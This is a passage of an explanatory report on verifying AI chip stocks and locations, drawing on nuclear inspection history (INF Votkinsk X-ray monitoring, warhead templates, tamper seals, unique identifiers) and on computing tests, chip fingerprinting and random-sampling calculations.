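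The arrangements for the detectors dealt with the problem that had defeated the inspectors at Oak Ridge. The Americans brought three detectors, and the Soviet side chose one to buy and study for 30 days. Since the Americans did not know which one the Soviets would choose, they could not safely hide a spying device in any of them. The other two stayed in the Soviet Union, inside American tamper-proof containers in a storeroom that needed both sides' keys. Before an inspection, the Americans could spend up to four hours checking the containers and testing the detectors.

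Under an AI chip treaty, inspectors could likewise bring several identical test computers and let the host choose one to take apart. This would work best with simple equipment, since a host can examine a neutron counter more thoroughly than a modern computer with millions of lines of code.

### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The Soviet Union assembled SS-25s at a factory in Votkinsk, in the Urals, that had previously assembled SS-20s. American inspectors had the right to watch the factory's gate at all hours, year-round, but could not go inside. This permanent inspection of whatever leaves a factory is called portal monitoring. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, another part of the official history, describes how the inspectors would check for a banned missile leaving the factory.

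Inspectors again relied on one well-chosen difference, the length of the missile's second stage, which was 2.87 metres on an SS-20 and 3.07 metres on an SS-25. CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough to take a railway carriage, could measure the stage inside its canister. The memorandum gives the resolution as 7.2 millimetres per pixel, so the 20-centimetre difference would cover about 28 pixels, which was enough to tell the missiles apart.

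The agreement allowed the Americans to X-ray only the second stage and a narrow margin around it. The Soviets could shield the rest of the missile and place radiation detectors on the carriage to check where the beam had gone. If the picture showed too much, the inspectors had to erase it and start again. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened to look at the missile.

The two sides argued over these protections. Lifflander (2015) traces the "Votkinsk missile crisis" of March 1990 to a disagreement over whether CargoScan was ready for use. Soviet officials had raised concerns about safety, operating procedures and the storage of the images on magnetic tape. When a carriage with a missile came out on 1 March, the American commander asked to scan it and the Soviet side refused. The carriage waited in a building at the gate, where Americans watched it constantly, while both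 governments considered what to do.

On 9 March the Soviet side said it was removing the carriage. The American commander protested and asked to see inside the canister, and the Soviet side opened it. Two more carriages left the same day after inspectors checked them by hand, without X-rays. The US secretary of state complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the factory. By the end of the month the X-ray machine was running under revised procedures.

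Opening the canister was a useful fallback for the inspectors, but the dispute showed that a host can delay a test by questioning the equipment. Safety complaints can be sincere, and outsiders may struggle to tell when they are not. A chip agreement would therefore need to specify what happens if the test computer fails or the host refuses to connect it. At Votkinsk, a carriage could leave without a scan if the inspectors could not repair a fault within four hours, unless the Soviet side had caused the fault or it was beyond anyone's control. Such a rule keeps a factory running, but it also lets the host benefit from a breakdown whose cause is unclear.

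INF inspectors never reported an SS-20 in an SS-25's canister. Their methods may have deterred cheating, or the Soviet Union may never have intended to cheat. Unlike FT-34, the inspections included no planted fakes, so the inspectors' detection rate was never measured.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Inspectors can check a missile with a neutron detector without learning much about the design of its warhead. To confirm that an object is a warhead, they need more detailed measurements, which revealed secrets in FT-34. Scientists have worked on several ways to confirm a warhead without revealing its secrets.

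An attribute test checks whether the object has properties that any warhead of that kind should have, such as plutonium above an agreed mass. The owner has to reveal only the threshold. But a fake can have the same properties. All the fakes in FT-34 contained some fissile material, so they would all have passed a test for its presence. Adding more attributes makes a fake harder and more expensive to build, but passing the test still does not prove that the object would explode.

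In a template comparison, inspectors measure a trusted example and see whether other objects match it. The neutron benchmark for the SS-25 was a simple template. A detailed template can reject objects that would pass an attribute test, but it contains more secret information. Inspectors also need a good reason to trust the example. They might choose a missile at random from an active base, assuming that a state would not arm its own forces with dummies.

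Either test can work behind an information barrier, a device that measures the secret properties and shows the inspectors only a yes or a no. In 2000, American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos. It checked several attributes of a plutonium weapon component in a closed container without displaying the measurements. This showed that the method could work on a real component with a cooperative owner. Getting both sides to trust the device is harder. The owner may fear that it stores the measurements, and the inspectors may fear that a hidden instruction makes it display a yes regardless of what it measures. The host's laboratory in FT-34 had in effect been a rigged device of that kind, since it reported the results the host wanted.

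Zero-knowledge verification is meant to avoid recording the secret at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes a 2014 proposal by Alexander Glaser and colleagues to compare an object with a template by firing neutrons at both. Suppose a genuine warhead would produce 6,000 counts in one detector, and the owner wants to keep that number secret. The two sides agree that the final total should be 10,000, and the owner secretly loads the detector with 4,000 counts beforehand. If the object is genuine, the inspector sees a total of about 10,000 and learns nothing about the 6,000. If someone has removed material and the object produces 6,500 counts, the total is 10,500. Random variation in a count of 10,000 is about 100, the square root of the total, so a difference of 500 would stand out.

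An owner could try to load the detector with 3,500 counts to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly decides which loaded detector to use on the template and which to use on the object under test. An owner who has prepared one detector for the template and another for the fake has an even chance of guessing the assignment correctly. After *k* independent rounds, the chance of escaping detection is 1/2ᵏ, or about 3 per cent after five rounds.

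Glaser and colleagues supported their proposal with calculations of what would happen if someone diverted material from a warhead. In 2016 R. Scott Kemp and colleagues proposed a different system, which checks an object's shape and isotopes. It protects the result with a physical version of a cryptographic hash, a scrambled fingerprint that does not reveal the original. Kemp called it the first "unspoofable" system, a strong claim given that the researchers had tested it only in simulations. Laboratories have since tried both approaches on stand-in objects, but no treaty has used either on a warhead.

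These methods also prove only that an object matches its template. If the template is a fake, a perfect copy of the fake will pass.

### Switching on a server

In the memo, AEC staff doubted that any examination could positively identify a real weapon "short of firing the devices", which they did not consider sensible. The specialists who had complete access on paper identified every weapon correctly, but some were only 99 per cent sure that the weapons would explode with full force.

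A server is much easier to test, because an inspector can switch it on and give it a calculation. The test also measures how fast the server can calculate, which matters more than its appearance if an agreement limits computing power. The US government reasoned similarly about its 1960s proposal. According to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission memo, officials had decided that it did not matter whether the destroyed weapons were real as long as the agreed amounts of uranium and plutonium were handed over.

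A suitable test is to have the chip multiply two large matrices, or tables of numbers, because AI models spend most of their computing time on such multiplications. Suppose the inspector chooses a random starting number, from which the chip generates two matrices with 100,000 rows and columns each. Multiplying them in the ordinary way takes about 2 × 100,000³, or 2 × 10¹⁵, operations. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly what a modern AI chip can do, finishes in two seconds. An ordinary processor that manages 10¹² operations per second would need more than half an hour, and a box with no working electronics could not do the calculation at all.

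As soon as the chip has its answer, *C*, it sends the inspector a short digital fingerprint of the answer. This stops the clock and prevents the owner from changing the answer later. The chip then copies the full answer to the inspector's storage.

The inspector does not need an equally powerful machine to check it. A method that the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s is enough. The inspector picks a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, and compares

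*A*(*Br*) with *Cr*

The two sides are always equal if *C* is correct and differ at least half the time if it is wrong. A wrong answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing checks with 20 random lists, and all 20 checks together take less than a thousandth of the work of the original multiplication. The inspector must choose the lists only after receiving the fingerprint, because a chip given them in advance could produce an answer that passes the checks without doing the full multiplication.

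Inspectors can check the server's answer themselves, which is a big advantage over the uranium analyses in FT-34, where they had to trust the instrument that produced the number. The owner's control of the server does not help a wrong answer pass the check. Inspectors still need their own clock and computer for this.

If the work takes *W* operations and the correct answer arrives in time *t*, whatever produced it ran at an average speed of at least *W*/*t*. *W* needs a safety margin because clever algorithms can reduce the number of operations. For example, one well-known method replaces every eight block multiplications with seven. With a sensible margin, an empty case or an old server with a new label would fail this test.

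### Help from another machine

The calculation proves that a fast machine exists, but not that it is the one in front of the inspector. A cheap computer inside a dummy could pass the starting number to a real server elsewhere and return its answer. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip to a server 1,000 kilometres away would add about ten milliseconds to a two-second test. The inspector could not detect such a small delay among the ordinary differences between chips. A longer calculation would make the delay even harder to detect.

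The alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case did not function, but a better-prepared smuggler could have connected dummies to the missing servers in China, which would have responded when inspectors tested the dummies.

The surest remedy is to isolate the server. Inspectors could move it to a shielded room, connect it to their own power supply and storage, and disconnect it from every other machine. They would also have to look inside for a hidden radio or a second computer. This follows the agency's 1969 recommendation that inspectors control the laboratory. It is practical for a small number of servers, but isolating every machine in a large data centre would take far too long, so inspectors would have to choose a sample.

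Inspectors could also test many servers at once without moving them. Suppose an owner declares that a hall contains 1,000 AI chips. If inspectors test ten at a time, ten real chips with hidden connections could answer for the entire hall. If they give all 1,000 chips different problems at the same moment and every answer arrives in two seconds, the owner must have access to about 1,000 chips somewhere. Testing all the owner's declared sites at the same time would prevent chips at one site from answering for another. Only chips that the owner had rented or left out of the declaration could then answer for missing ones.

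A simultaneous test would therefore be quite good at showing that an owner controls as much computing power as it declares, but much worse at showing that the chips are in the building, which is what an export-control officer wants to know. A smuggler could still pass the test using undeclared chips in China. Measuring the hall's electricity use would help a little, since a server with eight AI chips can draw around ten kilowatts, but a smuggler could use a heater to draw the same power.

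Servers in boxes pose a more basic problem, because an inspector who checks only the boxes has the lowest level of access in FT-34. An agreement or an export licence could require the owner to provide power and cooling for a few servers that the inspector chooses. Portable test equipment would be even better, because a cheating owner could prepare the test room in advance.

### What the owner would reveal

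A functional test reveals less of an owner's secret information than a warhead inspection does. Most AI chips are commercial products, so inspectors can buy an example from the manufacturer and take it apart. This also solves much of the template problem, because inspectors can bring their own specimen instead of trusting one from the inspected party. They can then compare its weight, power use and even X-ray image with those of the server in the rack. Military chips and chips that a company designs for its own use would need more protection.

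The sensitive part of a commercial server is usually the information in its memory, such as a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or a customer's data. The owner can save its work and clear the memory before the test. The owner can also write the test program, since the inspector checks the answer and not the code. The inspector would learn how many chips work and roughly how fast they are, which should already be in the declaration.

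The owner also loses some computing time. Stopping 10,000 chips for ten minutes wastes about 1,667 chip-hours, or $5,000 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. Interrupting a service with thousands of users could cost more, and restarting a large training run can be troublesome. These objections to frequent tests are real, but much smaller than the objections to letting a rival X-ray a nuclear weapon.

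A functional test catches dummies, because a slow chip cannot imitate a fast one without help. But a fast chip can easily imitate a slow one by waiting before it answers, so the test does not catch powerful chips that an owner has disguised as ordinary equipment, as the smugglers in Operation Gatekeeper allegedly did with false labels. These chips are more like the SS-20, a banned item inside a permitted container. To find them, inspectors would have to open some of the machines that the owner describes as ordinary and compare the parts inside with known examples. As with the missile canisters, the inspectors should choose which machines to open, and they should be able to open one even when nothing about it looks suspicious.

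## Can serial numbers, tags and seals be trusted?

An inspector who has seen a server complete a test calculation still does not know which server it is. An exporter may want to confirm that the machine is the one it sold, and a treaty inspector needs to detect whether the owner has already shown the same chips at another site. Inspectors have usually relied on serial numbers, tags and seals for this, but even security professionals confuse their functions.

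An inspector uses a serial number to find the right line of the declaration, but anyone who can read the number can print it on something else. A tag attaches the number to the object, as a licence plate does for a car. Johnston and Garcia, in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, explain that a security tag must be hard to counterfeit and hard to "lift", which means moving it to another object without damage or detection. Sun allegedly lifted the stickers that ended up on the dummy servers, so they may well have been genuine.

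A seal shows whether anyone has opened something since the last inspection. Locks resist entry and alarms report it immediately, but a seal only records it for the next inspection. A seal needs a unique mark, because otherwise a cheat could replace it with an identical one. A tag must show whether anyone has tampered with it, because otherwise someone could remove it without leaving a trace.

### How easily seals fail

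The best evidence on seals comes from the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The team, led by the physicist Roger Johnston, spent years trying to defeat seals, which means opening a seal and then closing or replacing it without the inspector noticing. Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, an early study about protecting computers and storage media, covered 94 seal designs.

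By 2006 the team had examined 244 designs closely, from cheap mechanical seals to electronic ones, and had defeated every one. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, gives these figures for the fastest attack on each design, by one practised person working alone with simple tools:

| | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
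| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of repeating it on another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

At the mean time and cost, one person could open and reseal 1,000 servers in about 23 hours for $620, plus the tools. Such a seal would hardly slow down an owner who wanted to remove the chips between inspections.

Expensive seals were only slightly harder to defeat, with each extra dollar adding an average of 0.3 seconds to the time needed. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that half of the designs were in use for high-security purposes, including 46 for nuclear safeguards. Electronic seals had more parts to attack, and inspectors tended to believe the reader even when the seal was visibly damaged.

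The evidence for the 100 per cent defeat rate is weaker than the figure suggests. The team developed 393 attacks but put only 7 per cent of them, about 28, through rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. It tested another 7 per cent informally. For just over half, users saw a demonstration or heard a briefing and agreed that the attack would work. For the remaining 34 per cent, the team relied on its own experience to judge that the attack would work. Some of those attacks might have failed against an alert inspector. Johnston was also promoting a new type of seal that the team had invented, which gave him a reason to stress the faults of existing ones.

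Even so, a hostile government could spend far more time and money on defeating a seal than the team did. Johnston and Garcia also report that for about 15 per cent of an earlier set of 289 seal defeats, the team found no method, including laboratory forensics, that would reveal the tampering.

Experience alone did not make people good at spotting attacks. At a conference on security seals, Johnston's group showed 72 tamper-detection experts food and drug packages, some of which an undergraduate had quickly tampered with. The experts did no better than chance. In another experiment, volunteers compared genuine and counterfeit impressions of clay seals like those used in the ancient world. They were wrong nearly a third of the time and judged too many genuine impressions to be fake, even though the researchers had told them that fakes were rare.

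Nobody had told the volunteers what to look for. The counterfeits were on average 7.5 or 9.5 per cent smaller than the originals, depending on the material. A side-by-side comparison could have revealed the difference, but modern inspectors seldom have a genuine seal with them either.

Johnston concludes that inspectors need to learn how people attack the particular seal they are checking, and to practise on attacked seals. About 60 per cent of the team's attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, most often a change in how people fitted or checked the seal. The advice is sensible, but neither article compares trained and untrained inspectors, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Few users seem to have taken the advice, and *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) found that they almost never made even the simple changes.

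### Sealing someone else's property

A company seals its own warehouse to guard against thieves, but under a treaty the warehouse's owner is the suspect. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, call this a "backwards security problem". The inspected state can use its national laboratories to work on a seal for months while the inspectors are away. In some cases inspectors may not touch the items and can only watch the host's staff fit or remove the seal, which gives the staff a chance to cheat that few seals were designed to guard against.

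The IAEA has been slowly replacing its seals. Since the 1960s its inspectors have used a copper and brass seal about the size of a coin, which closes over the ends of a wire looped around a container or door. To check it, an inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff examine the unique markings inside. The agency verified more than 17,000 unpowered seals of this general kind in 2021, according to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*.

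Besides the work involved, the age of the design was a concern. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada et al., 2024) points out that the longer a seal design stays in service, the longer an adversary can exploit any weakness in it. In 2020 the IAEA published about 40 requirements for a successor. One was that nobody should be able to reproduce a seal's identifying feature.

The metal seal's replacement is made of aluminium and polycarbonate. An inspector takes three reference photographs when fitting it and, on the next visit, uses a special reader to compare them with new photographs on the spot. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) says the agency is still phasing out the metal seal. A new electronic seal has also begun to replace its predecessor and is in use at eight facilities in four states. For some stores of nuclear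 material, the agency has installed laser systems that detect anyone entering the area, which can remove the need to seal every container.

When inspectors check seals on site, they don't have to wait for a result from Vienna, but they depend more on the device that reads the seals. Wagman says the IAEA tried prototypes in extreme conditions, but gives no defeat times to compare with Johnston's. The agency reports that its electronic seals, cameras and other monitoring systems were available more than 99.9 per cent of the time. That figure measures reliability, so a seal that someone had secretly defeated could still count as available.

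A seal can also raise a false alarm. White and colleagues tested a prototype that turns black when air gets in. Of the 83 they assembled, one darkened for no apparent reason and four more darkened when the researchers threaded the wire through. Later, every version with openings for a wire darkened with age, some so badly after three or four months that an inspector might have suspected tampering. At 55°C or above, the seals darkened noticeably within days. A seal for a hot, working server would have to overcome the same problem.

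Seals would be harder to rely on in a data centre than on a cask of nuclear waste, which can stay shut for years, because technicians have to open servers to replace faulty parts. If one server in 100 needed opening each month, a hall with 1,000 servers would have ten broken seals a month, and the owner could attribute every one to a repair. Inspectors could instead seal the whole room and watch its door, or require the owner to keep every part that technicians remove. Either measure would be less convincing than an unbroken seal on each server.

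### Numbers on missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union used a much simpler system for nuclear missiles. Under START, signed in 1991, the owner marked each missile for a mobile launcher with a "unique identifier", a production number it could not use again. New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, extended this to all the long-range missiles and heavy bombers it covered. Each side also had to notify the other when it moved one, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains.

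On site, inspectors read the numbers and compared them with the declared data. The host would have had to explain any missile whose number was unlisted or belonged at another base. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The host's escort chose the place from which inspectors could read each number.

Inspectors did not always see the number on the missile itself. Under the US State Department's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol*, START inspectors were to read the number on the launch canister for some mobile missiles. They could read the number on the missile's first stage if it was visible without opening the canister, or if the missile was removed for destruction. Submarine missiles sit inside launch tubes, which caused a similar difficulty under New START. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on the Replication of Unique Identifiers* (2013) records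 talks about copying a missile's number onto its launcher so that inspectors could read it there. In such cases, inspectors relied on the owner to have put the missile with that number inside the canister or launcher.

There is no public report of a swapped missile under either treaty. This is weak evidence that the numbers were secure, since the owner could easily have painted the same number on two missiles. Inspectors could have been sure of this only by finding both missiles before the owner moved or repainted one. The numbers were useful because they tied each missile to a history of declared movements, which a cheat had to keep consistent through years of inspections. New START also limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, all of them large. A country could have a million AI chips, and a technician can carry several at once.

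American officials had considered a stronger tag from Sandia National Laboratories, which they demonstrated to the Soviet delegation in 1989 during the START negotiations. It consists of thousands of tiny reflective particles scattered through a clear adhesive, each at its own angle and depth, as Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues describe in *Passive Optical Tag for Complex Geometric Applications with Non-Contact Reader*. When a reading device shines light on the tag, some particles glint and others stay dark. The inspector compares this pattern with a reference image taken the day the tag was installed.

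A forger can copy a printed code or even a hologram with the same equipment the manufacturer used. In a reflective particle tag, the particles settle at random, so even the manufacturer cannot make the same tag twice. To copy one, a forger would have to place thousands of particles individually, at the correct angles, in three dimensions. Tolk's *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* says that Sandia designed the tags to resist copying and transfer to another object, even after years in the hands of a very determined adversary. That resistance was never tested under the treaties, because the negotiators settled for ordinary serial numbers.

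The owner of a nuclear weapon may fear that attaching a foreign device to it would make it less safe or conceal a sensor. Sandia also proposed a "buddy tag" that stays near the weapon without touching it. At a short-notice inspection, the owner has to produce one tag for every weapon, and motion sensors in the tags would reveal any tags rushed in from elsewhere. Inspectors could use this to check a limit on the number of weapons without identifying individual ones. The method could suit a treaty that caps the number of AI servers, but it would not help an exporter trace a particular shipment.

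### A name inside the chip

AI servers already have serial numbers on the outside, and many owners add barcodes or radio tags to track their equipment. Johnston and colleagues warn against treating these inventory tags as security devices. Tag manufacturers usually assume that everyone wants the count to be right, and the Los Alamos team found radio tags easy to lift or counterfeit.

A chip can also identify itself electronically. The usual method, attestation, relies on a secret key that the manufacturer stores in the chip and a matching public key. The verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its secret key to sign that number together with a statement of its identity and state, such as its firmware version. The verifier then checks the signature with the public key. The number is new each time, so an old reply can't be reused.

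A signature from the chip is a big improvement on a sticker. The dead replicas in the Supermicro case could not have signed anything. Copying a serial number would not help a cheater either, because the signature depends on a secret that the chip never displays. But as with a test calculation, the signed reply may come from a machine elsewhere.

Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract the keys stored in it. A decoy with a stolen key could then produce the same signatures as the real chip.

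One response is to make the chip destroy its key when someone tampers with it. Johnston's new seals worked on this principle, which he called "anti-evidence". An ordinary seal must preserve signs of tampering, and a cheat can repair the damage or fit a fresh seal. An anti-evidence seal holds a secret and erases it when opened, so the cheat would have to guess the secret. With a four-byte secret, the chance of guessing correctly is one in 4.3 billion.

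Baker and colleagues say that tamper protection for AI chips, both on the chip itself and around the server, still needs more research. They also warn that a state may not trust security features designed by a foreign supplier. A Chinese inspector, for instance, might wonder whether an American chip would sign a false statement on request. Chips already in use with weak security might need replacing.

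### Fingerprints from manufacturing

No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, and the differences affect how each chip runs. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by these differences instead of by a stored key. The differences arise at random, like the particles in Sandia's tag, but they are part of the chip itself, so nobody can transfer them to another chip.

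The test is a race. A GPU contains many processing units that work in parallel, and the program makes them compete to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the number it finds there, which shows its place in the queue. Slight physical differences influence who gets there first, and after many rounds the recorded numbers form a fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, *x* and *y*, Tee and Happel add up the differences between them:

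*d*(*x*, *y*) = |*x*₁ − *y*₁| + |*x*₂ − *y*₂| + … + |*xₙ* − *yₙ*|

A small distance between two fingerprints suggests that they came from the same chip. The verifier supplies a random starting number, or seed, that changes the delays and the competitors in the race. If every race were identical, an owner could record the result once and keep resending it. In a separate check on eight GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

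For the main experiment, Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs through a cloud provider. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the register and two as the later inspection. The program then matched each inspection run to the closest fingerprint in the register. It identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time, and every time when it could use the better match from two runs.

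A perfect score on 24 chips does not rule out errors. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the paired runs extends down to 98.5 per cent accuracy, which would mean 150 mistakes among 10,000 chips. A larger register would also make the task harder because the program could confuse more pairs of chips. There are 276 possible pairs among 24 chips and about 50 million among 10,000. Tee and Happel expect a larger system to need more runs per chip.

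The experiment was also easier than an inspection because every GPU was in the register and the program always chose the nearest match. An inspector may face an unregistered chip, which this method would misidentify as a registered one. To reject such a chip, the inspector needs a maximum distance beyond which a fingerprint does not count as a match. A limit that is too strict will reject genuine chips, because runs on the same GPU occasionally differed a lot, while one that is too loose will accept unregistered chips. The paper does not report error rates for such a limit.

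Tee and Happel also leave open whether a fingerprint survives transport, a restart or a change of temperature. Chips routinely go through all three, so a fingerprint that drifted would cause the same trouble as Sandia's darkening seals. They have not ruled out that an adversary could simulate a chip well enough to forge its answers, or run the program faster than expected. Running it faster would undermine any attempt to locate the chip by timing its reply. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that a cheat who had beaten the known ones would still risk being caught by a new one.

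For now, fingerprints would be most useful as a second check on chips that can already identify themselves with a cryptographic key, since a thief who had copied the key would still have to imitate the hardware. Both methods depend on a trustworthy register. Tee and Happel propose fingerprinting each chip before it is sold, but it is too late to do this for the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have reportedly moved already. Inspectors could register those chips when they first find them and recognise them on later visits, but the fingerprint would not show who had bought them or how they got there.

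## How many items must be checked, and with how much notice?

A test calculation can show that a server works, and a fingerprint may show which server it is. But a large data centre has thousands of servers, and inspectors will seldom have time to test each one. They can test a random sample instead, and the sample size they need is fairly simple to calculate. The calculation holds only if the owner cannot fill gaps left by missing servers before the inspectors arrive or influence which servers they pick.

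### The size of the sample

Suppose an owner declares *N* servers, of which *d* are dummies, and inspectors test *n* at random with a test that never fails. The first server they pick is real with probability (*N* − *d*)/*N*. If it is, *N* − 1 servers remain, of which *N* − *d* − 1 are real, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance that every server in the sample is real. The detection probability is the remainder:

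*P* = 1 − [(*N* − *d*)/*N*] × [(*N* − *d* − 1)/(*N* − 1)] × … × [(*N* − *d* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)]

Solving this for *n* is awkward, so nuclear inspectors use a shortcut. Each dummy has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out of the sample, so all *d* stay out with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If the inspectors accept a chance β of missing them all, they need

*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

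An IAEA technical manual (1982) applies this to 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kilograms of uranium. The inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss if 1,500 kilograms are missing. A cheat would have to empty at least 75 containers to take that much, so *d* is 75 and the inspectors must check 470 containers. They can set *d* by deciding how large a loss matters, without guessing how many containers a cheat has emptied.

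The approximate calculation tends to give a slightly larger sample than necessary. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* found that the excess is never more than three items in cases relevant to safeguards.

If 500 of 10,000 servers are dummies, 59 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only ten are dummies, inspectors need about 2,588 checks for the same chance. The share of dummies matters much more than the size of the stock. In a hall of 1,000 servers with 50 dummies, inspectors would still need 57 checks. Ten missing servers, which might hold 80 chips, would probably be acceptable under a treaty on large-scale AI work, but 500 would hold about 4,000 chips, which is enough to matter.

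A cheat gains nothing by spreading the dummies over several sites if inspectors sample every site. With 2,000 servers at each of five sites, the formula gives 12 checks per site, or 60 in all. The chances of escaping detection at each site multiply, so the overall chance of escaping stays at about 5 per cent however the cheat divides the 500 dummies. But if all the dummies are at one site and inspectors visit only one site, chosen at random, their chance of detecting the dummies cannot exceed 20 per cent, however many servers they test there.

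*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applies similar mathematics to finding forbidden training runs. Chips would save occasional records of the model they were training, and inspectors would need to find only one chip with an incriminating record or signs of tampering. For an owner with 100,000 Nvidia H100s, inspectors would need 771 samples a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. A run the size of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, uses far fewer chips, so catching it would take about 24,300 samples a year.

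For a worldwide stock of ten million faster chips, Shavit estimates 232,000 samples a year for the larger type of run. If each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Several owners could each lend a few chips to a shared run, so inspectors would have to sample everyone's chips as if they belonged to one owner. The number of inspectors is encouraging, but it would be enough only if they notice any tampering on the chips they examine.

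### Taking a little from many items

A cheat can remove only part of the material in an item. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a Los Alamos training course, distinguishes three grades of defect. An item with a gross defect has lost all or most of its nuclear material, and a quick test for the presence of material will expose it. In spent fuel ponds, for example, inspectors can look for the faint light the fuel gives off (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019, *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*). An item with a partial defect is missing a fraction of its material, so inspectors have to measure how much is there. A bias defect is a loss so small that inspectors need a laboratory analysis accurate to within 1 per cent to detect it.

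Geist gives the example of a cheat who wants 75 kilograms of uranium from a stock of 200 items holding five kilograms each. The cheat could empty 15 items or take 7.5 per cent from each of the 200. The IAEA's standard is a 50 per cent probability of detection for low-enriched uranium and 90 per cent for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. For a 50 per cent probability in this example, the agency's software prescribes six quick tests, three measurements and one laboratory analysis. A single laboratory analysis is enough because a cheat who takes very little from each item has to tamper with nearly all of them.

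A dummy server has a gross defect. A server with half its chips removed has a partial defect, and one with slightly slower chips than declared has something like a bias defect. An owner could divert 4,000 chips by replacing 500 eight-chip servers with dummies or by taking one chip from each of 4,000 servers. Inspectors who checked only that a server switched on would miss the second method no matter how many servers they tested. Counting the working chips in six random servers would give them a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

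### When the test misses

In the 1967 field test, inspectors caught only about 4 per cent of the falsified uranium analyses. If a test catches a dummy with probability *q*, each check succeeds with probability *qd*/*N*, and the detection probability becomes

*P* ≈ 1 − (1 − *qd*/*N*)^*n*

With *q* at 4 per cent, 59 checks against 500 dummies give a detection probability of about 11 per cent instead of 95. These are the checks that inspectors would need to get back to 95 per cent in a stock of 10,000:

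| Chance that the test catches a dummy | Checks needed, 500 dummies | Checks needed, 10 dummies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 59 | 2,588 |
| 50% | About 120 | About 5,180 |
| 4% | About 1,500 | Impossible: testing all 10,000 once gives 34% |

When the sample is a small part of the stock, doubling the catch rate *q* helps about as much as doubling the number of checks *n*. A better test is therefore worth buying if it raises the catch rate by a larger factor than it raises the cost per check. Raising the catch rate from 4 to 90 per cent helps about as much as doing 22 times as many checks, whereas raising it from 90 to 99 per cent helps only as much as doing a tenth more. If the test is weak and there are few dummies, inspectors have to use a better test, because they would run out of servers before they had done enough checks.

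The formula also assumes that tests miss dummies by chance. If a cheat has designed a dummy to beat a particular test, every copy will beat it, and *q* is zero. Thousands of identical replicas, like those in the Supermicro case, would pose this problem. Testing a few servers with a different, stricter method would then help more than hundreds of extra checks of the usual kind.

### Who chooses, and when

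An owner who chooses the sample can make sure that every server in it is real. Even a small influence is dangerous, because an owner who may declare 500 servers too busy to test can exclude 500 dummies. Baker and Avellar both favour random samples that inspectors specify by serial number. If inspectors cannot test a selected server, they should record it as unverified rather than replace it with an easier one.

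When inspectors reveal their choice also matters. Of 59 randomly chosen servers, only about three will be dummies, so an owner who sees the list a day early needs to find about three real servers to replace them, rather than 500.

Avellar proposes a random return request, in which officials would name certain chips and the owner would have to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. This has the advantage of letting officials examine the chips on their own premises. But a smuggler might manage to bring back three chips in two days, and a courier's records would show only where the parcel was sent from, not where the chip had been the day before. A shorter deadline or a much larger sample would make the request harder to satisfy.

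Avellar also expects the requests to add only slightly to the replacements data centres already make. In the study cited for this, about 0.45 per cent of the GPUs needed replacing each year, or 45 in a stock of 10,000. Requesting 59 chips would more than double that number but still affect fewer than one chip in 100, so the burden seems acceptable, though it is not negligible.

Even a perfectly random sample won't reveal missing servers if the owner can borrow replacements from another site before each inspection. Suppose an owner declares 5,000 servers at each of two sites but has only 5,000 in total. If inspectors visit the sites on different days and the owner has time to move the servers between visits, every server they test will be real.

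If the inspectors can fingerprint the servers, they can look for any that appear at both sites. With 100 random fingerprints from each site, they would have about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one server in both samples, if the fingerprints are reliable at that scale.

### Hours, not days

The IAEA counters borrowing with simultaneous inspections, in which inspectors visit two or more facilities in a country at the same time or within a short period. The agency's safeguards glossary does not define that period in hours. The right interval depends on how fast the operator could move the material.

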